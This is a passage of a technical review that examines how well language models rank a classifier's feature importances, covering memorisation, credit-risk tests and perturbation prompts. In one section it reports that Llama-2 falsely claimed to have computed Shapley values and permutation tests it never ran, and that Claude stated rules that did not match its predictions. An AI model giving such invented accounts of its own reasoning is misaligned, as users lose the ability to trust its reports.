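Still, someone who can identify the useful features will usually get part of a classifier's ranking right, because training pushes a classifier towards features that predict the outcome. The simplest case is a least-squares linear model with independent features, where the outcome and all features are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each coefficient then equals that feature's correlation with the outcome, $\beta_j = \rho_j$. Ranking the features by correlation therefore gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient, so a good enough domain prior could reproduce the classifier's ranking without any information about the classifier.

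This stops working when features are correlated with each other. For two features with correlation $r$, the first coefficient becomes

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\rho_1 - r\,\rho_2}{1 - r^2}$$

and the second has the same form with the roles swapped. Suppose features A and B have correlations of 0.5 and 0.45 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, and an independent feature C has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. The coefficients are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. A ranking by correlation puts B second, although the model doesn't use B at all. But a feature-selection test would barely register the mistake, because A and B together explain 25% of the variance in the outcome and A and C explain 29%.

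The relationship between names and outcomes also varies from table to table. Jeong and colleagues point out that two data sets with identical column names can have completely different distributions, for instance because of how their rows were selected. If a lender approves only applicants with high FICO scores, its borrowers' scores will vary little and may predict little about who defaults.

Two classifiers can use different features even on the same table. Two studies used language models as classifiers and applied SHAP to their predictions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three language models with LightGBM, a tree ensemble similar to XGBoost, on loan data. Loan sub-grade, loan grade, annual income and interest rate were among the top features for all of them. But the order differed, and two of the language models in particular spread more importance over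 features such as loan purpose and home ownership. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found less agreement. On financial data, the SHAP values of language models and LightGBM were weakly correlated, and they agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50–60% of the time, where chance is about 50%.

Such differences limit how well a ranking based on names alone can do, since that ranking is the same for both classifiers. If the two classifiers' rankings have a Kendall's tau of $t$ with each other, no single ranking can have an average tau above $(1+t)/2$ with the two, because it agrees with exactly one of them on each pair of features they order differently. If $t = 0.6$, the best possible average is 0.8.

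### Agreement with SHAP and other measures

Jeong and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare the scores from LLM-Score with six standard measures of feature importance. Two of these, SHAP and permutation importance, depend on a trained model, so comparing against them is the most direct test of whether names are enough to rank a classifier's features. For SHAP, the researchers used each feature's global importance in an XGBoost model. For permutation importance, they shuffled one feature's values at a time and measured how much worse a logistic or linear regression performed.

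The other four measures use only the data. They are the Pearson and Spearman correlations with the outcome, mutual information (how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome), and the Fisher score (how far apart the classes are on that feature, relative to the spread within each class).

Larger language models' scores generally agreed better with the measures of feature importance, but no one measure consistently matched the scores best. Jeong and colleagues give the correlations only in a chart, and describe those for the Llama-2 models as quite low. If the scores reflected what XGBoost computes, we would expect them to agree better with SHAP than with measures that involve no classifier. They seem closer to a general estimate of how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome.

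No ranking could match all of these measures, because they rank features differently. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) compared the rankings from Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, mutual information and SHAP. Spearman's ranking was the closest to the others, with a Kendall's tau of 0.65.

Asking a language model which measure it used does not reliably reveal the answer. Jeong and colleagues asked language models to score the importance of the number of pregnancies in predicting diabetes, and then to explain how they had arrived at the score. In one conversation, Llama-2 13B replied that its score of 0.8 was based on Shapley values. In another, it described training a logistic regression and shuffling the column about 1,000 times. It had done neither, since it had no data. GPT-4 described its score of 0.7 as based on general knowledge, which is possible.

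The scores are also somewhat arbitrary. Asking for a number between 8 and 24 instead of between 0 and 10 changed the order of the features, though less for larger language models. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models score the importance of survey variables several times. Agreement between the runs, measured by Kendall's W, mostly averaged between 0.25 and 0.5. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.2 for five random rankings. Part of any disagreement with SHAP is therefore noise, which can be reduced by averaging several answers, as Jeong and colleagues did for GPT-4.

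### How much could come from memorised data sets?

Many public data sets are in the training text of language models, so good results could partly come from memory. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rows from a data file and asked for the exact next row. Both models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular data sets tested. For four of the data sets, including the Pima diabetes data, the researchers also found evidence that the models had memorised rows from the middle of the file.

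Memorisation inflated GPT-4's accuracy. The model predicted which Titanic passengers survived with an accuracy of 0.96, which fell to 0.82 when Bordt and colleagues slightly changed some digits and disguised names and identifiers. Such changes made no difference on data sets that GPT-4 had not memorised.

But GPT-4 also did reasonably well on unfamiliar data as long as the feature names were meaningful. On a new census data set, it predicted income with an accuracy of 0.78, which fell to 0.57 when Bordt and colleagues removed the names and rescaled the values. This suggests that general knowledge about, say, education and income accounts for much of the performance. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) likewise found that a language model relied on recognisable feature names, but could not determine whether memorisation or general knowledge was responsible.

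Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, compared data sets from before and after a training cutoff. They built a system of GPT-4o agents that analyse the features, retrieve similar labelled rows and predict the outcome. Its competitors were AutoML programs, which automatically train and combine many conventional models. On five well-known older data sets, the agents often beat AutoML. On six data sets that the paper describes as released after the cutoff, they usually did worse (the scores are AUROC):

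| Data set | AutoGluon (AutoML) | GPT-4o agents with ten retrieved rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student depression | 0.912 | 0.842 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.997 | 0.809 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.946 | 0.912 |
| Students' use of AI tools | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Rental prices | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Intensive care admission | 0.915 | 0.731 |

Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that memorisation explains the success on older data. The evidence is suggestive, but the two groups of data sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The paper's reference list dates both depression data sets to 2023, although the text puts their release after September 2024.

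The study tested predictions for individual rows, which require much more precise information than ranking features does. An analyst might know that blood pressure matters for intensive care admission without knowing where the threshold lies. In a side experiment, Sanatizadeh and colleagues found that XGBoost predicted better than the language model, but that the language model was somewhat useful for identifying relevant variables.

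LLM-Select allows a more direct check, because four of its 14 small data sets came out after the training cutoffs of all the language models. GPT-4's scores got a median of 90% of the way from random selection to the LASSO on the ten older data sets, and 85% on the four newer ones. With so few data sets, this difference could easily be chance. The result for the memorised Pima diabetes data, 97%, doesn't stand out either. The hospital data provide another check, because the records are not publicly available and Jeong and colleagues extracted the tables themselves.

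So memorised rows probably explain little of GPT-4's success at choosing features. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 memorised analyses of the older data sets. Popular data sets have many public notebooks and tutorials, some of which presumably include importance rankings. A test that asks for the next row of a file would not detect whether a language model had memorised those rankings.

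## Can a language model rank the features behind one prediction without examples?

In the tests published so far, language models that see only one case and its prediction identify the classifier's most important features little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Most of the evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who tested three commercial language models on the LendingClub data.

### The credit-risk test

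Geng and colleagues removed the columns that LendingClub recorded after making a loan, since these could reveal the outcome, and trained both classifiers on 70% of the loans. They then drew 500 borrowers from the remaining loans, balanced across correct and incorrect predictions, so errors are more common in the test than in ordinary lending. This probably matters little, because the language model has to explain the classifier's prediction, whether or not it was correct.

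Neither classifier is very accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, is 0.27 for the logistic regression and 0.38 for XGBoost. A random classifier would score about 0.14, the share of loans that default.

The language models were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt included the borrower's feature values, the predicted probability of default and the type of classifier. Its instructions were to use only the borrower's values, copy the feature names exactly and return nothing but the list, which ruled out written reasoning in the answer.

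A computed ranking depends on the classifier's parameters and on the average value of each feature, which SHAP uses as its reference point. This prompt includes neither, so the language model has to fill in both from its domain prior. For example, it has to judge whether an income of $30,000 is low for a LendingClub borrower without seeing the average income.

In one condition, the model had to name the top four features, because US lenders commonly give about four reasons when they turn down an applicant. In the other, it had to rank all 24.

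### The top four

The table shows how many of the reference's top four features appeared in the language model's top four. The last row gives the result expected from 500 random lists.

| Classifier | Language model | No hits | One hit | Two hits | Three hits | Mean Overlap@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 155 | 293 | 52 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 381 | 110 | 9 | 0 | 0.064 |
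| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 366 | 132 | 0 | 0 | 0.066 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 151 | 275 | 69 | 5 | 0.214 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 133 | 273 | 89 | 5 | 0.233 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 | 184 | 9 | 0 | 0.102 |
| Either | Random guessing | 228 | 215 | 54 | 4 | 0.167 |

Three of the six scores are below chance. The best, Claude's 0.233 for XGBoost, is only 8% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Claude averaged 0.93 correct features per borrower, compared with 0.67 for guessing. No language model found all four features for any borrower, and none found more than two for the logistic regression.

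Claude's lists included none of the logistic regression's top four features for 381 of the 500 borrowers. If a lender had used these lists to explain the predictions, about three quarters of borrowers would have received none of the four main reasons. This is most likely because Claude gave many borrowers similar lists, which left out the features that usually ranked highest in the reference.

For the logistic regression, however, GPT-4-turbo had fewer complete misses and many more single hits than guessing would produce, but about the same number of double hits. It could have produced this pattern by listing one feature that is often in the reference's top four, such as annual income, for most borrowers.

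How far below chance a language model scores seems to depend on details of the test. The earlier version of the paper used 200 borrowers (50 from each combination of predicted and actual outcome), an older Gemini model, and prompts for ten features instead of four. The three language models had an Overlap@3 of 0.11 to 0.16 for the logistic regression, where chance is 0.125, and 0.22 or 0.23 for XGBoost. The scores were again higher for XGBoost, but Claude's score for the logistic regression was only slightly below chance.

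### All 24 features

Gemini often failed to return a valid list of all 24 features, so the full-ranking results cover only the other two language models. The length of the list can't fully explain these failures, because Gemini reliably returned a valid list when the prompt supplied the ranking and asked for a copy. It also returned a valid top four for all but a few borrowers.

These are the average values of Kendall's tau, which Geng and colleagues compute over the features that both top-K lists share:

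| Classifier | Language model | K=5 | K=10 | K=15 | K=20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.060 | 0.171 | 0.083 | 0.126 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.108 | −0.238 | −0.113 | 0.159 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.217 | 0.256 | 0.166 | 0.115 |

The K=5 column means little because the two lists often share too few features to form a pair. At K=20 there are plenty of pairs, and the language models ordered 53% to 58% of them the same way as the reference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

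For the logistic regression, Claude's values put only about 38% of the shared pairs in the right order at K=10, worse than random. At K=20, which includes less important features, they put 58% in the right order, better than random and the best result in that column.

Agreement near the top matters most, because a few features usually account for most of a prediction. In another credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), six features made up 80% of the total absolute attribution in the median case. Tau at K=20 therefore depends largely on the order of features that barely affected the prediction.

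### Does XGBoost fit the domain prior better?

Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models did better on XGBoost because it is the stronger classifier. In their explanation, a classifier that predicts default more accurately has probably learned the real risk factors, which the language models' training text also describes. A domain prior should therefore match XGBoost better than it matches the weaker logistic regression.

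Some of the results fit this explanation. All three language models had a higher Overlap@4 for XGBoost, and at K=5 both language models' feature order also agreed better with XGBoost's. But only Claude had a large difference between the classifiers. GPT-4-turbo's scores of 0.199 and 0.214 are so close that the difference could be random, and Gemini scored below chance on both classifiers.

The pattern reverses for longer lists. At K=10, 15 and 20, the lists from both GPT-4-turbo and Claude shared more features with the logistic regression's reference than with XGBoost's. Their tau at K=20 was also higher for the logistic regression. A domain prior that was simply closer to XGBoost would not explain this reversal.

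Tests with feature names alone don't support the explanation either. Jeong and colleagues found that the features GPT-4 chose worked well in linear models, and that language models' importance scores agreed no more consistently with XGBoost's SHAP values than with simple correlations.

There is also a problem with the comparison itself. Geng and colleagues used coefficient contributions for one classifier and SHAP values for the other, so both the classifier and the definition of importance changed at once. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, changing the classifier made less difference than changing the method:

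| Comparison | Overlap@10 | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five classifiers, average over pairs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| SHAP and LIME | 0.80 | 0.43 |

SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features, and LIME's first feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Those results come from other loan data, but they suggest that the difference between the logistic regression and XGBoost could plausibly have come more from the choice of reference than from the choice of classifier. Computing SHAP values for the logistic regression as well would be a simple check.

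### Scaling and centring

The logistic regression's reference may be unusual, a possibility Geng and colleagues don't discuss. They describe how they turned text columns into numbers, but don't mention standardising the numeric columns (rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) or centring them. Without centring, even an average FICO score makes a large contribution, and any feature with a value of zero contributes nothing.

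The published examples suggest that this is what happened. The sample ranking from the copying test, apparently for the logistic regression, starts with the two FICO scores and ends with delinquencies, bankruptcies, recent credit inquiries and derogatory public records. Those last four are the only features with a value of zero for the California borrower in the sample prompt. The paper doesn't say whether the prompt and the ranking belong to the same borrower, but most borrowers probably have zeros in several of these columns.

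For a borrower with 75.3% revolving utilisation, a sensible analyst who has never seen the classifier might list utilisation, interest rate, debt-to-income ratio and loan grade. In the sample ranking these are 16th, 17th, 11th and 12th, so the list would score zero. The borrower's region of the country ranks above all four, at 8th.

The XGBoost reference looks much more like the analyst's list. For the borrower with the lowest predicted risk, the top four features by SHAP value are interest rate, annual income, revolving utilisation and loan purpose. SHAP measures effects relative to the average prediction, so a language model that picks out a borrower's unusual values should match SHAP values better than uncentred contributions.

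Uncentred contributions could also explain why the pattern reverses in the longer lists. A language model will tend to put "0 bankruptcies" near the bottom because it gives little reason to expect default, and with uncentred contributions the reference ranking puts it there too. With SHAP, a zero can matter, because having no recent inquiries may lower the predicted risk relative to the average borrower. Agreement about the bottom of the list would raise the logistic regression's scores at large K without improving its top four.

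With all three language models, two solved examples raised Overlap@4 more for the logistic regression than for XGBoost. This is also what one would expect if the logistic regression's reference was hard to guess and the examples revealed it.

None of this proves that the reference caused the low scores. Someone with the stored answers could test this by subtracting each feature's mean before computing the contributions and then rescoring the lists, without running the language models again.

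### Near-duplicate columns

The LendingClub table has other near-duplicates besides the two FICO scores. The sub-grade (B3, for example) contains the grade (B), and the interest rate rises with both. A classifier can divide its weight among such columns in many ways without changing its predictions much.

In a logistic regression, the division can depend on the units. Geng and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose one column is always $c$ times another, so $x_2 = c\,x_1$. The prediction depends only on $\beta_1 + c\,\beta_2$, and the penalty is smallest when $\beta_2 = c\,\beta_1$. The ratio of the two contributions is then

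$$\frac{\beta_2 x_2}{\beta_1 x_1} = c^2$$

If the grades are coded from 1 to 7 and the sub-grades from 1 to 35, without rescaling, sub-grade is roughly five times grade, so its contribution would be about 25 times as large. If both columns were standardised, $c$ would be close to 1 and they would rank side by side. In the sample ranking, sub-grade is 3rd and grade is 12th. Unscaled inputs would tend to produce such a gap between two versions of the same rating, although the data also influences the division because real columns are not exact multiples of each other.

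For the FICO scores, $c$ is almost exactly 1, so the penalty gives them nearly equal coefficients and they rank next to each other. This happens in both the sample ranking and the solved example for the safest borrower. A language model that lists only one FICO score to avoid repetition can then get at most three of the top four.

Tree ensembles have a similar problem. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* used a larger set of LendingClub loans, made between 2007 and 2016, and compared LightGBM with three small language models that predicted repayment themselves. These are the average absolute SHAP values for some of the features:

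| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

LightGBM relied mostly on sub-grade, while the language models relied more on grade. Both features are LendingClub's own rating of the loan, which mattered in all four models, but an overlap score would count this as a disagreement about two features. The real difference was loan term, which was the third most important feature for LightGBM and had almost no effect on the language models' predictions.

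Researchers could reduce the problem by treating the two FICO scores as one feature, and grade, sub-grade and interest rate as another, before scoring. The table would then have 21 features, so they would have to recalculate the chance level.

### Other tests and newer models

Choosing a reference is a general problem for logistic regression. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) compares several evaluation methods on the same regression and finds that they use different "true" importance scores. One method uses the model's weights, which are the same for every case. The paper favors Model-Intrinsic Additive Scores (MIAS), which depend on the case's feature values and its position relative to the decision boundary.

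*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027) used MIAS to test language models on several public data sets. The language models did not consistently recover the true contributions, but with few or no examples in the prompt they performed about as well as LIME. The poor results for logistic regression are therefore less likely to come entirely from one badly chosen reference. The comparison with LIME also suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

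In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) ran a similar test on hospital records. They trained XGBoost to predict acute kidney injury and kept its 50 most influential features. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight language model, the records of 300 patients and asked it for its own prediction and the five features that mattered most.

Without examples, Qwen's top feature matched XGBoost's top SHAP feature for 2.3% of patients, and guessing would match 2%. Their full five-feature lists overlapped more than chance would predict. The average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either list) was 0.145, compared with about 0.06 for random lists of five out of 50. The lists shared a little over one feature per patient on average, and random lists would share 0.5.

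Dasula and colleagues also report a disagreement score of 1.54, which is 1 minus Kendall's tau. The tau of −0.54 mostly reflects how little the lists overlap, rather than a reversed ranking. The measure puts every feature missing from a list in sixth place, so with the usual correction for ties, two lists that share no features get a tau of −0.71. Random lists would average about −0.62.

This test differs from the credit-risk one because Qwen was explaining its own prediction, which could legitimately depend on other features. But its predictions were no better than chance, and it identified none of the patients with kidney injury. Its lists are therefore best read as prior medical assumptions about which measurements matter.

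No published zero-shot test of this kind appears to use a reasoning model from 2026. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and the other two language models in the credit-risk test date from 2025. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) includes a directly prompted language model among its baselines, but it uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The low scores may therefore understate what current models can do.

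A stronger model might estimate typical values in loan data more accurately, and so better identify which of a borrower's values are unusual. It might also infer that "contributed" could mean coefficient times value, and rank the FICO scores accordingly. But even an excellent model would have to guess whether a particular classifier relies on grade, sub-grade or interest rate.

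## Does it help to show how the classifier's output changes with its inputs?

It helps, at least for finding the most important feature. When Kroeger and colleagues showed GPT-4 how a classifier responded to small changes in a case, it ranked the features much better than guessing would, but its top three matched the classifier's coefficients far less well than LIME's did. The task was also easier than it looks, because they seem to have picked examples in which the important features had changed the most.

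### The prompts step by step

For each case, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the case by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature.
2. Run the classifier on the copies.
3. Choose 16 copies, with equal numbers from the two classes where possible.
4. Write each one as a line of text that lists the change in every feature and the change in the predicted class. The features are called A, B, C and so on.
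5. Ask which features are most important in driving the output, and have GPT-4 explain its reasoning before it gives a ranked list on the last line.

The noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the others, so a feature's correlation with the output reflects only that feature's own effect. Looking for correlations is therefore sound here, although it often isn't in ordinary data.

The plain prompt lets GPT-4 choose its own strategy. The guided prompt instructs it to build the ranking one feature at a time and to weigh the positive and negative correlations with the output. Kroeger and colleagues tested both prompts on 100 cases from each of four data sets, with a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers as the classifiers.

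For the logistic regression, this is the feature agreement with the coefficients, averaged over K = 1, 2 and 3:

| Data set | Random | SHAP | Plain prompt | Guided prompt | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 0.502 | 0.723 | 0.790 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Recidivism | 0.308 | 0.473 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 1.000 |
| Credit | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.609 | 0.646 | 0.988 |
| Adult | 0.130 | 0.387 | 0.589 | 0.669 | 0.963 |

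The gradient methods also scored 1 or very nearly 1 on all four. GPT-4 closed 58% to 75% of the gap between random guessing and LIME with the guided prompt, and 53% to 63% with the plain prompt.

The benefit of guidance may not extend to the neural network. The guided prompt's PGU was slightly worse than the plain prompt's on three data sets and slightly better on Adult, but all four differences are within about one standard error.

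GPT-4 was much better at finding the top feature than at ordering the rest. On Blood, Credit and Adult, rank agreement averaged 0.72 at K=1, 0.45 at K=2 and 0.38 at K=4. In one published reply, GPT-4 noted that features A, B and C of the Blood data all had a strong influence and that D had a weaker one. It did not compare the sizes of the three strong effects and listed those features alphabetically, answering A, B, C, D when the correct order was A, C, B, D.

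### Where the 72.19% comes from

The best-known figure from this work is 72.19%, the accuracy with which language models identified the most important feature. The abstract of an earlier version, *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023), reports it as an average over four data sets and two classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network. But the measure requires a known top feature, and only the logistic regression has one. The revised paper describes the same figure as an average over four data sets and three prompting strategies, and its chart covers only the logistic regression.

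A table in the revised paper gives top-feature accuracy for three prompting methods:

| Data set | Random | Plain prompt | Average of the three methods | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 19% | 98.8% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Recidivism | 13% | 1.1% | 25.7% | 100% |
| Credit | 7% | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Adult | 6% | 71.6% | 83.5% | 99% |

The third column averages 72.6%, which is close to the headline figure but not identical.

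GPT-4's 1.1% accuracy on Recidivism is mostly the result of a near tie between two features. Their coefficients are nearly the same, and GPT-4 usually put both in its top two, but it listed them alphabetically, which happened to be the wrong order. With a guided prompt that kept a running ranking, accuracy rose to about 50%. The mistake was also small when measured by the classifier's behaviour. Adding noise to every feature except the one GPT-4 chose moved the prediction by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.096 when the correct feature was left unchanged and 0.113 when a random one was.

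If the letters had been assigned the other way round, Recidivism could have scored close to 100% and the headline figure would have been around 90%. Each data set has only one correct ranking, so the 400 test cases are four questions, each asked 100 times with different noise. A score of 100% on Credit means that GPT-4 reliably found one particular feature. The paper calculates its standard errors as if the cases were independent tests, so those errors deserve little weight.

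### Does GPT-4 match the standard methods?

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that the language model performs on par with LIME and the gradient methods. This holds for the PGI scores on the neural network:

| Data set | Random | SHAP | Plain prompt | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.116 |
| Recidivism | 0.092 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| Credit | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
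| Adult | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.229 |

The claim depends heavily on the measure, though. For the logistic regression on Adult, the plain prompt's answers got 95% of the way from random guessing to LIME on PGI, but the same answers got only 55% of the way on feature agreement. On Credit, the figures were 98% and 53%.

PGI can be high even when much of a feature list is wrong, because one large effect can dominate it. In a linear model, noise on several features at once moves the output in proportion to the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Suppose the three largest coefficients are 1, 0.3 and 0.3, and the rest are close to zero. The correct top three then scores $\sqrt{1 + 0.09 + 0.09} \approx 1.09$. A list with the top feature and two useless ones scores about 1, or 92% as much, although its Overlap@3 is only 1/3. We would therefore expect near-parity on PGI from a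 language model that usually finds the top feature but is unreliable about the others.

GPT-4 also beat SHAP and Gradient × Input, but both measures favour large coefficients, which those two methods don't try to find.

For the neural network, GPT-4 beat a version of LIME limited to 16 samples, the same number as in the prompt. This doesn't show that a language model needs fewer runs of the classifier, because the 16 examples came from a pool of 10,000 copies, and balancing the classes means running the classifier on the pool first. The language model was also slower, taking about 1,550 seconds on average to explain 100 cases, compared with 10 seconds for SHAP and 1.3 seconds for LIME.

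### The choice of the 16 examples

The published prompts suggest that the 16 examples were far from a random sample of the noisy copies. In the Blood prompt that GPT-4 answered correctly, feature A changes by at least 0.2 in every line. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a change that large should occur in about one copy in 22. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, is:

| Feature | Average size of change | Correct rank |
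| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.29 | 1 |
| C | 0.17 | 2 |
| B | 0.10 | 3 |
| D | 0.08 | 4 |

Unselected noise would average 0.08 for every feature. Sorting the features by the size of their changes gives exactly the right ranking without using the classifier's outputs.

Choosing the copies with the most extreme predictions would produce this pattern. If $z_j$ is the noise added to feature $j$ and $t$ is the resulting change in the log-odds, then for a logistic regression

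$$\mathrm{E}[z_j \mid t] = \frac{\beta_j\, t}{\sum_k \beta_k^2}$$

Among copies with a large $t$, each feature's average change is therefore proportional to its coefficient. In the Blood prompt, the average changes in the four features combine to a shift of 3.4 standard deviations, which matches the shift expected from the eight highest and eight lowest of 10,000 predictions.

Selection on this scale makes the task much easier. For a case near the decision boundary, the class label of a random copy corresponds to an average shift of only 0.8 standard deviations. The signal in the selected examples is about four times as strong, so 16 of them are about as informative as 300 random ones. If LIME's 16 samples were random draws, GPT-4 had a large advantage in that comparison.

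GPT-4 sometimes used the sizes of the changes directly. In a published reply about Adult, it described the data as insufficient, then guessed a ranking based on those sizes. The guess correctly put D first, and D had changed by at least 0.27 in every line shown. None of the next three features in the list belonged in the top four.

The selection may also help explain why the format of the examples mattered. Kroeger and colleagues found that GPT-4 did significantly better on Adult when the prompt listed changes than when it listed the altered values. They point out that with changes, the language model doesn't have to subtract the original case from every line. Listing changes also makes unusually large ones easy to spot.

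Increasing the number of examples to 64 lowered feature agreement, rank agreement and PGI on Adult, while LIME improved with more samples. Kroeger and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the prompt. With 13 features, 16 examples contain 208 numbers and 64 contain 832. Any sensible statistical method would extract more from the longer list, so the limit was in how GPT-4 processed the numbers.

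### How well do newer models read rows of numbers?

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its results may not hold for current models. The more recent evidence mostly concerns a related task, in which a language model predicts the labels of new rows after seeing labelled ones. It suggests that long prompts and many columns can still cause problems.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) complete training tables and asked it to classify the remaining rows. The columns had numbers instead of names, and the model had no tools, so it couldn't write code to fit a classifier. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops specialised models for tables that compete with general language models on this task.

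To separate the effect of the number of columns from that of the data's difficulty, the researchers multiplied each table by a random matrix, which replaces the original columns with a chosen number of mixtures of them. Eight conventional methods did as well or better with more columns. Claude did worse, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most data sets than always guessing the most common class. The same happened when the researchers spread simple two-dimensional patterns over as many as 64 columns, although this added no real complexity.

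Several other explanations failed. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time made a difference. Claude could also read wide tables. When one column contained the answer, Claude found and copied that column almost perfectly, even among 60 others.

This fits the pattern in the ranking test surprisingly well. GPT-4 usually found a single dominant feature, which resembles the column that contains the answer. Ordering the remaining features requires comparing many weaker signals, which is closer to what Claude failed to do with the mixed columns. But the analogy is loose, since ranking features requires much less precision than predicting every row.

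Even accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee a good ranking. With two columns, Claude's predictions agreed with those of a nearest-neighbour method at 91% of the points tested. Such a method copies the label of the most similar row and never estimates how much each column matters. Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to state the rule behind its predictions on 20 two-column tasks. The stated rule matched the true pattern in only six. In four others, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong.

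*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* looks more encouraging at first.

In this 2026 paper, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters predicted the values of unfamiliar functions from examples. Their errors were close to those of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, and were no higher for functions with more inputs. But the functions had at most four inputs, far fewer than the 16 columns at which Claude's predictions became useless, so the two results are compatible.

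In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026; an earlier version appeared that May as *LLMTabBench*), Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues tested smaller or older language models, including GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen3, on 99 data sets. Some of the tests used synthetic tables with uninformative column names and increasing intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the rows vary. As the dimension rose from 4.8 to 32, AUROC without examples fell from 0.608 to 0.526 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.602 to 0.516 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

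In the researchers' results, Qwen3 had undergone about half of its total decline by a dimension of about nine, and GPT-4o-mini about a seventh. The decline is more gradual than the researchers describe, since they put the threshold at that dimension and say the decline is nearly complete by then.

This decline also probably does not measure how well the models read numbers. With no labelled examples and no meaningful names, a language model cannot know which values go with which label. The researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, so a guess in the wrong direction counted as much as one in the right direction. The scores may therefore mostly show how well a simple guess, such as "larger numbers mean yes", happens to separate the classes. More relevantly, adding labelled examples produced a significant improvement only on the simplest of these synthetic tables.

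On real data sets with meaningful names, examples did help, but the benefit soon levelled off:

| Change in number of examples | Model | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | GPT-4o-mini | +0.038 |
| 8 to 64 | GPT-4o-mini | +0.018 |
| 0 to 4 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +0.035 |
| 16 to 64 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +0.021 |
| 16 to 64 | GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.025 |

TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, improved from 0.696 to 0.845 as the number of examples rose from 4 to 64. This resembles the contrast between GPT-4 and LIME, where only LIME, the statistical method, made good use of the additional examples.

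More examples don't always stop helping so early. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compared five language models with three conventional methods at predicting numbers in 20 scientific data sets, this time with the variable names in the prompt. With five examples, the language models had a higher median R² (the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions explain) than the conventional methods on 19 of the 20 data sets. With 100 examples, well beyond the 64 that hurt GPT-4's rankings, the two groups were about level, with medians of 0.865 and 0.846.

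The names probably account for much of the difference. Grushina and colleagues found that real column names and a task description together raised the AUROC of most of their models by 0.10 or more with no examples, but by only about 0.03 or less with 64 examples. Names matter most when the prompt contains little data, and 16 lines is little data for a table with 24 features.

Using the real names of the LendingClub features instead of letters would therefore presumably give the best ranking, but we wouldn't know whether a correct ranking came from the classifier's outputs.

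## Does it help to show worked explanations of other cases?

Worked explanations raise the scores, in some tests by a lot. But a language model can score well just by repeating the feature lists in the examples. Neither of the two main studies reports how well repetition alone would do, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from anything else.

Someone has to compute the feature rankings in the worked explanations first, and anyone who can do that can usually rank the new case's features the same way. The main exception is an outsider who has only a few finished explanations, for example from the vendor of a scoring model.

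### Four examples with lettered features

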